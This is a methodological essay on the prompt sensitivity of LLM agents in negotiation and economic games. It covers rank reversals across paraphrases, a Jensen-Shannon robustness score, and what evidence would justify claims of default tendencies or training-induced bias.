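| Prompt | Model X | Model Y | X minus Y | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prose | 58% | 50% | +8 | 0.008 |
| Prose with a job title | 60% | 51% | +9 | 0.003 |
| Longer prose | 57% | 50% | +7 | 0.020 |
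| Bullets | 46% | 58% | −12 | Below 0.001 |
| Average | 55.25% | 52.25% | +3 | |

With a standard deviation of 0.30, each difference has a standard error of 3 points. At the Bonferroni threshold for four tests (0.0125), X is significantly better under plain prose and under prose with a job title, and Y is significantly better with bullets. The difference under longer prose favours X but is not significant.

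Pooling all 800 games per model gives X a lead of 3 points, with a 95% interval from 0.1 to 5.9. This would support the claim that X is better on average over these four prompts, weighted equally, but not the claim that X is the better buyer in general. To test the general claim, the experimenter has to treat the four differences between the models, one per prompt, as the data. These have a standard deviation of 10 points, so their average has a standard error of 5. Because four values give only a rough estimate of the spread, the 95% interval uses a multiplier of 3.18 instead of 1.96. It runs from −13 to +19 points, so the results don't establish which model is the better buyer in general.

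The experimenter can therefore report the four results and say that the ranking depends on the prompt. A firm that uses the bulleted prompt should prefer Y, whatever the average is. If the gap between X and Y kept varying this much from prompt to prompt, it would take about 18 prompts to narrow the interval for prompts in general to 5 points either way. Dropping the bulleted prompt as an outlier would raise X's average lead to 8 points, but fixing the list of prompts in advance would prevent the experimenter from doing this.

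Reversals like this happen in practice. In the games of Huynh and colleagues, Grok paid the most into the pool under the original prompt, at 35.1 units against 20.9 for Claude Haiku 4.5 in second place. Under the second rewording, Grok paid 20.6, slightly less than Claude's 20.9. When the researchers deleted two phrases that hinted at an equal split, Qwen rose from the lowest payer to the second highest. In the creativity study, Grok 4.1 ranked first with the "most creative person" prompt and as low as eleventh with others, while Gemini 3 Pro was first or second every time.

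Earlier work on question answering found that rewording a prompt can change how models rank. According to *GYROval* (2026), Mizrahi and colleagues reported in 2024 that 15 of 25 tasks had at least one pair of paraphrased prompts that ranked models in roughly opposite orders. More recently, Romanou and colleagues found that a single change to the prompt altered the ranking of models in 63% of cases. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) used five paraphrases of the instructions to a judging model. On one task, the rankings from the different paraphrases had an average correlation of 0.18, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

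Counting reversals can make rankings look less stable than they are, because two models with nearly equal scores will swap places by chance. *Brittlebench* used single runs, so some of its 63% may be noise. A reversal matters more when one model is clearly ahead of the other under one prompt and clearly behind under another, as in the invented table.

A ranking should come with a measure of uncertainty. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) provides one for a leaderboard of models that turn text into numbers for search. The method draws new sets of tasks and prompts from the originals, allowing repeats, and recalculates the ranking. After 1,000 rounds, each model has a range of ranks, such as second to sixth. For bargaining agents, the experimenter would redraw items and prompts in the same way.

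Messing reanalysed Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of agents that carry out tasks on a computer, using results for 17 models under six harnesses. A harness is the program that gives an agent its prompt and tools, so Messing counted each one as a prompt variant. The published intervals did not overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of models next to each other in the ranking. Once the intervals included the interaction between model and harness, they overlapped for all 16 pairs.

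### A robustness score for choices

Averages and standard deviations suit prices and shares. For choices such as "cooperate" or "defect", Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues propose a score that compares how often a model makes each choice under two descriptions of the same game. A score of 1 means the rates are identical, and 0 means the choices made under one description are never made under the other.

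GPT-4 cooperated in 0% of prisoner's dilemma games with the business story and 98.7% with the friends story, one of the largest changes in the data.

1. Average the two sets of rates. This gives 49.35% cooperation and 50.65% defection.
2. Measure how far each story's rates are from that average. For each choice, multiply its rate in the story by the base-2 logarithm of that rate divided by the average rate, then add the results. A choice that never occurs adds nothing. The business story gives 1 × log₂(1 / 0.5065) = 0.981. The friends story gives 0.987 × log₂(0.987 / 0.4935) + 0.013 × log₂(0.013 / 0.5065) = 0.918.
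3. Average the two distances. The result, 0.950, is the Jensen-Shannon divergence.
4. Subtract it from 1, which leaves a score of 0.05.

If there are more than two stories, the full version of the score uses the pair with the largest divergence. Adding stories can therefore only lower the score, so models' scores are comparable only if researchers tested the models on the same stories.

The score is harder to interpret than a difference in percentage points. A rise in cooperation from 50% to 60% gives a score of 0.993, while a rise from 0% to 10% gives 0.948. Noise also lowers the score. A model that cooperates half of the time under both stories would score about 0.98 on average if it played 15 games with each, because the two samples would rarely match exactly. The score should therefore appear beside the rates and the number of games.

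The published values have two further weaknesses. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues had to read the cooperation rates off charts, and their confidence intervals do not account for errors in those readings. They also reduced every effect by 30% before calculating their headline figures. They describe this as a deliberately cautious stress test, not an estimate of the error, and the data give no reason to choose 30% over 10% or 50%.

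| Model | Published score, after the reduction | Score without the reduction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.967 | 0.95 |
| GPT-4 | 0.651 | 0.50 |
| LLaMa-2 | 0.731 | 0.62 |
| All three | 0.783 | 0.69 |

Shrinking the effect is a cautious way to test whether stories affect choices, and the effect remains afterwards. But shrinking also makes every model look steadier than the data suggest, so readers may overestimate how reliable a model is.

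A model can look steady because the game has little effect on it, as seen earlier with GPT-3.5, and no correction to the data would solve this problem. An agent that always cooperated, whatever the payoffs, would score a perfect 1. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes the same flaw in tests of question answering. A question that a model gets wrong under every prompt adds no variation, so failing consistently makes the model look stable. The paper's solution is to measure variation only on questions that the model answers correctly under at least one prompt.

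In the shared-pool game, for example, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite paid 20.0 units under the original prompt and both rewordings, so it would get an almost perfect score for robustness. But it also paid 20.0 at every risk of catastrophe from 0% to 100%, even though any payment at 0% loses money. The model could respond to the stakes in some conditions, since its average payment at zero risk fell to 1.4 when the prompt stated that only its own payoff mattered.

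A robustness check therefore needs some games in which the payoffs change. In a price negotiation, the experimenter could raise the seller's cost from 60 to 80 while leaving the buyer's value at 100. The seller would then lose money on any sale below 80, so prices should rise. If they rise by about the same amount under every paraphrase, the agent is responding to the payoffs and not to the wording. If they hardly move, similar prices across paraphrases are not evidence that the agent bargains well.

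## What a prompted result can say about the model

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu report that the buyer's average share of the surplus in self-play ranged from 40% for OpenAI's models to 70% for Alibaba's. They warn that these shares describe behaviour "under a common prompting regime" and do not measure an intrinsic bargaining bias, because the buyer and seller receive different prompts. Yet they also rank the provider first among the "model-side factors a firm cannot prompt away", although none of their experiments tested whether a prompt could remove its effect. A simple test would be to tell Qwen3-Max, as a seller, to refuse any payment below $42 per unit. If it obeyed and still closed its deals, it would keep roughly half of the surplus instead of 9%.

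The warning therefore applies both to the size of the shares and to the claim that the gaps between providers would remain under other prompts. Most of the pattern remained when Liang and Xu removed free text or discounting, but every version kept the same role labels and headings.

### Five things behind one number

A model has no basis for naming a price unless the prompt states which side it is on and what counts as a good result. Even a minimal prompt, such as "You are the seller. Your cost is 60. Name a price", sets a language, a label for the role and an order of facts. A shorter prompt doesn't bring the experimenter closer to the model's true behaviour, because it leaves more for the model to fill in, such as whether the seller wants a high profit or a quick sale. Examining the model's internal activity doesn't avoid the problem, because that activity is also a response to some text.

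The result of a negotiation can be written as

buyer share = f(buyer's model, buyer's prompt, seller's model, seller's prompt, game) + chance.

A model has an intrinsic bias towards buyers if it pushes the share above some reference value whatever the prompts are. An experiment with one pair of prompts gives f only for that pair.

Whether a model looks neutral also depends on the choice of reference value. Google's average of 50% is neutral compared with an even split, but it is about five points above the buyer's share in equilibrium.

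An ultimatum game with repeated offers shows how much the counterpart's prompt can matter. In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (Yadav, Lan and colleagues, 2025), the proposer has up to five rounds to get a split of $10 accepted. Each prompt makes its agent greedy, fair or selfless. The main experiment covers 2,700 games with six models, and a later version of the paper adds a smaller test of four newer ones. The table shows how much of the money greedy proposers kept on average in that smaller test, counting only games that ended in a deal. Each figure comes from ten games in which the agents had no instructions on how to reason.

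| Greedy proposer | Fair responder | Greedy responder | Selfless responder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 85% |
| GPT-5.2 | 50% | 47% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 74% | 83% | 67% |

The proposer's model and prompt stay the same within each row, but Claude Opus 4.8 kept between half and nine tenths of the money, depending on one word in the other agent's prompt.

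The same prompt can affect models differently. The selfless proposer's prompt describes a selfless person as willing to give everything to others, but it also sets the goal of maximising the agent's own share. Against fair responders, Claude Opus 4.8 ended every game with nothing, while Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 17% on average. GPT-5.4 nano kept 60%, although only three of its ten games ended in a deal. The models apparently weighted the two instructions differently. Likewise, in the experiments of Ye and colleagues, the switch from prose to bullets greatly changed GPT-5.2's play but hardly affected DeepSeek V3.2's.

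In self-play, the same model is both buyer and seller, so the 91% share that Qwen3-Max's buyers obtained partly reflected the weakness of its sellers. Liang and Xu therefore call a bargaining advantage "relational, not intrinsic".

A model can also bargain differently as a buyer than as a seller. Liang and Xu had a language model flag cases in which an agent appealed to fairness in its messages while its private reasoning was self-interested. The rate of such cases was 9.3 percentage points lower for buyers than for sellers among Google's models, but 8.7 points higher for buyers among the Qwen models. Because the rate differed by role, a single label such as "honest negotiator" would not fit either family.

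### The case for crediting the model

If two models play the same game with the same prompts and counterparts, and their results differ by more than chance would explain, then swapping the models caused the difference. This conclusion applies only to the prompts in the experiment, so it does not show that the difference is intrinsic to the models.

Liang and Xu's results also suggest that models from the same company resemble each other. Nine models can be sorted into three groups of three in 280 ways. For each grouping, we can add up the squared differences between each model's self-play share and its group's average. Only two other groupings have a total as low as the grouping by company, or lower, so a resemblance at least this close would arise by chance about 1% of the time (3 in 280).

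That calculation supports a provider effect under these prompts, but the effect could be a general tendency or a shared reaction to the prompts' wording. Suppose every Qwen seller bargains more timidly when its prompt has a heading about its "information disadvantage". The Qwen models would then resemble each other in this experiment, but might not in one with a neutral heading.

A firm choosing an agent may not care about the distinction. If it will use one prompt for a year, the result under that prompt is more useful to it than an average over a hundred others. Liang and Xu advise firms to test the specific pairing of vendors in simulation before they delegate. But the firm controls only two of the five terms in the formula, its own agent's model and prompt. A supplier can change its model or prompt overnight, and the firm's own provider can update the firm's model.

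Some patterns also hold across considerable variation. When one side was much less patient than the other, all nine models stayed closer to an even split than theory predicts. The same happened when the three flagship models bargained with each other. With an impatient buyer and a patient seller, buyers got 46.1% of the surplus, compared with 13.1% in equilibrium. With the patience reversed, they got 80.6%, compared with 91.4% in equilibrium.

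Another such pattern is that weaker models more often agree to contracts that leave one side with a loss. Agents did so in 19.2% of negotiations between baseline models, 0.6% between mid-tier models and none between flagships. Among the baseline models, the rate was 36.2% for GPT-4o-mini and 20.0% for Qwen2.5-14B, neither of which reasons before it answers, but 2.9% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, which can reason first. The gap between weaker and stronger models remained when Liang and Xu removed discounting, changed the retail price or changed the seller's beliefs. Because every prompt told the agents to reject losing deals, the pattern shows how reliably a model follows a stated rule, but is weak evidence of what the model prefers.

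Liang and Xu expect regularities like these to hold in similar settings, but think specific shares and rankings will have to be measured again as providers update their models. The distinction is sensible, although they tested the regularities only on variations of one prompt design.

### What would justify "default tendency"

A default tendency is a pattern that persists over a stated, wide range of prompts and counterparts, even if the numbers change. Ye and colleagues say in their position paper that robustness concerns whether the stated claim holds within its scope.

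The number of prompts tested limits how general the claim can be. Suppose researchers draw n prompts at random from the range the claim covers, play enough games with each to see the result clearly, and find the pattern with every prompt. If a fraction q of the prompts in that range produce the pattern, the chance that all n do so is qⁿ. Setting qⁿ = 0.05 gives the smallest q that remains plausible at 95% confidence.

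| Prompts tested, all with the pattern | The pattern holds for at least |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% of prompts |
| 3 | 37% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |

One prompt therefore says almost nothing about the rest of the range, and paraphrases of it add little.

Three more pieces of evidence are necessary. The pattern has to hold against several counterparts, including a fixed program, so that it doesn't merely reflect one opponent's weakness. It has to survive swaps of labels and positions. And the agent's moves have to respond when the payoffs change. (Always offering 50 regardless of costs could also be called a default tendency, but the author should then describe it as insensitivity to the payoffs.)

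Qwen3-Max's weakness as a seller may well be a trait of the model rather than an effect of the prompts. It appeared against three different buyers, and in self-play it persisted when free text was removed. But the evidence so far shows only that Qwen3-Max is a weak seller under these prompts, because no one has tested it with prompts by other writers, neutral names for the two sides and no heading about a disadvantage.

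### What a claim about training would need

Saying that training produced a tendency is a stronger claim, because it identifies a cause. In pretraining, developers train a model to predict text from a very large collection. They then adjust it, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare the model's answers and further training makes the kinds they prefer more likely. Either stage could affect how a model bargains.

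To show that RLHF makes proposers generous, for example, a developer would train several versions of one pretrained model that differ only in the feedback, then have them all bargain under the same wide range of prompts. The developer would also have to repeat each training run, because two runs of the same recipe can produce slightly different models. If generosity varied with the feedback, the developer could conclude that the feedback caused the difference.

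The pretrained model alone is a poor control because it often fails to follow a role prompt. A change after RLHF might therefore mean that the model has become better at following prompts, not that it has a new preference. Outside researchers can run the proper comparison on models with public weights, but for most commercial models only the developer can.

Liang and Xu argue that their results don't fit the explanation that a training method common to all providers favours buyers. If it did, the three model families should all lean the same way, and they don't. Differences in training data, reward criteria, safety tuning or instructions to human raters could each produce the provider profiles. They leave the cause open, and say that isolating it would require varying the later training while holding the model's basic ability fixed.

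A tendency that comes from training can still depend on the prompt, because training also shapes how a model reacts to prompts. GPT-5.2 cooperates when its persona is written in prose and defects when the persona is written in bullets, and that reaction is as much a product of its training as a habit that never changes.

### From stable paraphrases to "structural properties"

Yadav and colleagues found that their greedy and selfless agents ended up with less extreme splits than expected, and they suspected that training for cooperation held the agents back. To check whether the wording of the prompts was responsible instead, they had Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrite the system prompts and ran the new versions on GPT-4o. The results changed little, and the appendix takes this as confirmation that the misalignment comes from "structural properties of the model's RLHF tuning" and not from phrasing.

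The test covered only greedy proposers, facing greedy, fair and selfless responders. The main measure was a deviation score, the distance in dollars between an agent's split and the split expected of a person with that character. On average, the rewording changed this score by at most $0.10. The agreement rate changed by at most two percentage points.

The proposer's payout changed more, rising by 6.2 against selfless responders under the new wording. If this is a total over ten games of $10, as in the main experiment, the proposers kept about six percentage points more of the money. The published figures are averages of signed changes, so increases and decreases from different rewordings could cancel out.

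At most, the test supports a claim about one model: when GPT-4o plays a greedy proposer in this game, its deviation score doesn't depend much on how Gemini phrases the prompt. This is useful because it makes it unlikely that the result is a fluke of one prompt's wording. But the test didn't vary GPT-4o's training, so it can't show which stage of training is responsible, or whether the later stages matter at all. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that they didn't compare against models that had only been pretrained and can't rule out an effect of the pretraining data, and they call the link to training a hypothesis. This cautious wording fits the evidence much better than the sentence in the appendix.

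The rewritten prompts also shared everything that Gemini kept from the original. The original prompt states that both players get nothing if the game ends without an accepted offer, and it tells the proposer to think about its payoff if the responder refuses. A rewriter that keeps the task's constraints will probably keep both sentences in some form. If these sentences make a greedy agent concede, they will do so under every paraphrase, and the stable result will look like a property of the model. An experimenter could test this by removing the instruction to think about a refusal and keeping only the rule about payoffs.

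It also isn't clear that greedy proposers failed to act greedily. Yadav and colleagues expected a greedy proposer to open by claiming at least 70% of the money. They point out that greedy proposers settled at 60% to 64% on average, but a settlement also depends on the responder. In the paraphrase test, GPT-4o's opening demands were within the expected range.

Greedy proposers from the four newer models opened by claiming at least 70% in all 24 conditions (an average opening deviation of zero). Claude Opus 4.8 did so against fair responders, who then refused four times in every game. In the fifth and last round, it offered an even split and the responder accepted. Yadav and colleagues count this as a breakdown of the greedy character, but an agent that wants money and expects another refusal has good reason to concede. When the responder was selfless, the same model kept about 90% in the first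 round.

A better test of trained generosity would pair the greedy proposer with a program that accepts any positive amount, with this rule stated in the prompt. A proposer that still offered $4 or $5 would have no strategic reason to do so.

The selfless agents need a separate explanation because the paraphrase test didn't include them. Their prompt told them both to be selfless and to maximise their own share. In one printed game, a selfless proposer running on Llama 3.1 reasons about how to satisfy both instructions, settles on $5 each, and then asks for $8. An experimenter should delete the instruction to maximise and run the game again before attributing such behaviour to RLHF.

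### Why sensitivity doesn't rule out a tendency

A model may still have stable tendencies when prompt wording has a large effect on its results. As a greedy proposer, Claude Opus 4.8 always opened by demanding at least 70%, although its final share ranged from 50% to 90%. An experimenter who recorded only the final split would call the agent unpredictable, but the opening demands show that it followed its instructions consistently against different opponents.

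A tendency can also be conditional. GPT-5.2 cooperates much less when this persona is in bullets, which shows sensitivity to format but is also a consistent pattern in the model's play. Ye and colleagues ran each version 30 times and found a difference far too large to be chance. A firm that knows about the condition can predict the agent's behaviour and choose the format it wants.

The direction of a result is often steadier than its size. Ye and colleagues varied which users had the most connections in their simulated social network. The weighted share of interactions between users on the same side of a debate ranged from 69% to 76%, and several of the differences were statistically significant, but most interactions stayed on one side in every version. In another comparison, users started with fewer connections to people who agreed with them, and the share fell to 46%. The claim that most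 interactions stay on one side therefore depends on the users' starting connections, but the evidence did not show that the simulated users behaved arbitrarily.

The same reasoning applies to price negotiations, where an author can test several claims on one set of games. The prompt may strongly affect a model's average share but not its tendency to make smaller and smaller concessions.

### When the scoring creates the sensitivity

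Some of the measured prompt sensitivity may come from the scoring method. Suppose an exam accepts only "Paris", and one prompt leads the model to write "Paris" while another leads it to write "the French capital". The second prompt scores lower even though the model knows the same fact in both cases. A scorer that recognises equivalent answers would remove the apparent effect.

The argument is much weaker when the answers are prices. A better scorer could recognize that "Paris" and "the French capital" mean the same thing, but payments of $3,400 and $3,000 divide the money differently however they are scored. If a program records the agreed price correctly and the price changes with the prompt, the bargaining has changed.

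The program still has to find the price, and it can extract the wrong one. Liang and Xu used GPT-4o-mini to extract the final terms from each conversation, then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeat the extraction for 300 negotiations. The two sets of results always matched on whether there was a deal. For the 276 deals found by both models, the results matched on every quantity to within half a unit and on every payment except one.

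The exception was a contract that gave a price per unit instead of the total payment. In a single game where 80 units cost $3,400, recording the unit price of $42.50 as the total raises the buyer's share from 54% to 209%. Liang and Xu searched all their negotiations, found four cases and corrected them, which changed the average shares by at most 0.2 percentage points. Extraction errors therefore can't explain gaps of 10 to 30 points between providers. A researcher who compares prompts should run the same check separately for each prompt, because one format might produce more ambiguous contracts than another.

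The argument is somewhat stronger when researchers turn the prices into a more elaborate score. In October 2026, Yadav and colleagues corrected a paper that had reported that greedy proposers matched human norms better when they departed from greedy strategies. The original analysis had compared the agents' choices with combinations of character and strategy that never occurred, and had treated the missing averages as zeros. Greedy agents chose a greedy strategy for 896 of 899 opening offers, and in the corrected analysis these offers matched the norms better than the three exceptions did.

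Another of their checks appears to have a similar problem. They first expected fair proposers to offer exactly half, then repeated the analysis counting any share between 30% and 70% as fair. In the first analysis, greedy proposers deviated from their norm by 62 cents more than fair proposers did from theirs, but in the second they deviated by $1.20 less. Widening the fair range can only reduce fair proposers' deviations, so the gap should have grown. The reversal suggests a problem with the scoring rather than a change in how the agents behaved.

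Scores based on the agents' own labels have another weakness. Responders had to describe each decision with a phrase such as "accept an unfavorable offer", and the prompt did not specify who the offer was unfavourable to. When selfless responders chose that label, they received an average of $4.37, close to half. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that the agents may have interpreted the phrase differently. Dollar amounts aren't ambiguous in this way, so a robustness check should use them for its main result.

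### Four statements and what each one needs

The figures in the last three example sentences are invented.

| Statement | Evidence it needs | Sentence an author could write |
|---|---|---|
| "Under this prompt" | Repeated games, with both prompts, both models and the game reported in full | "With the prompts in our appendix, Qwen3-Max buyers obtained 91% of the surplus from Qwen3-Max sellers." |
| "Across these prompts" | Equivalent prompts from a stated range, and an interval that includes the variation between them | "Over 20 prompts by 20 writers, model X's buyers averaged 58% against the same three sellers (95% interval: 53% to 63%)." |
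| "Default tendency" | The same pattern under nearly all of a wide range of prompts and against several counterparts, with labels and positions swapped and some payoffs changed | "Model X obtained more than half as a buyer under all 59 prompts and against all five sellers, so we call this a default tendency in English price negotiations." |
| "Intrinsic bias" | A result for every possible prompt, which no experiment can provide; a narrower claim about training needs versions of the model that differ only in one training step | "We do not claim an intrinsic bias. Adding this training step raised the buyer share by 6 points on average over the 59 prompts." |
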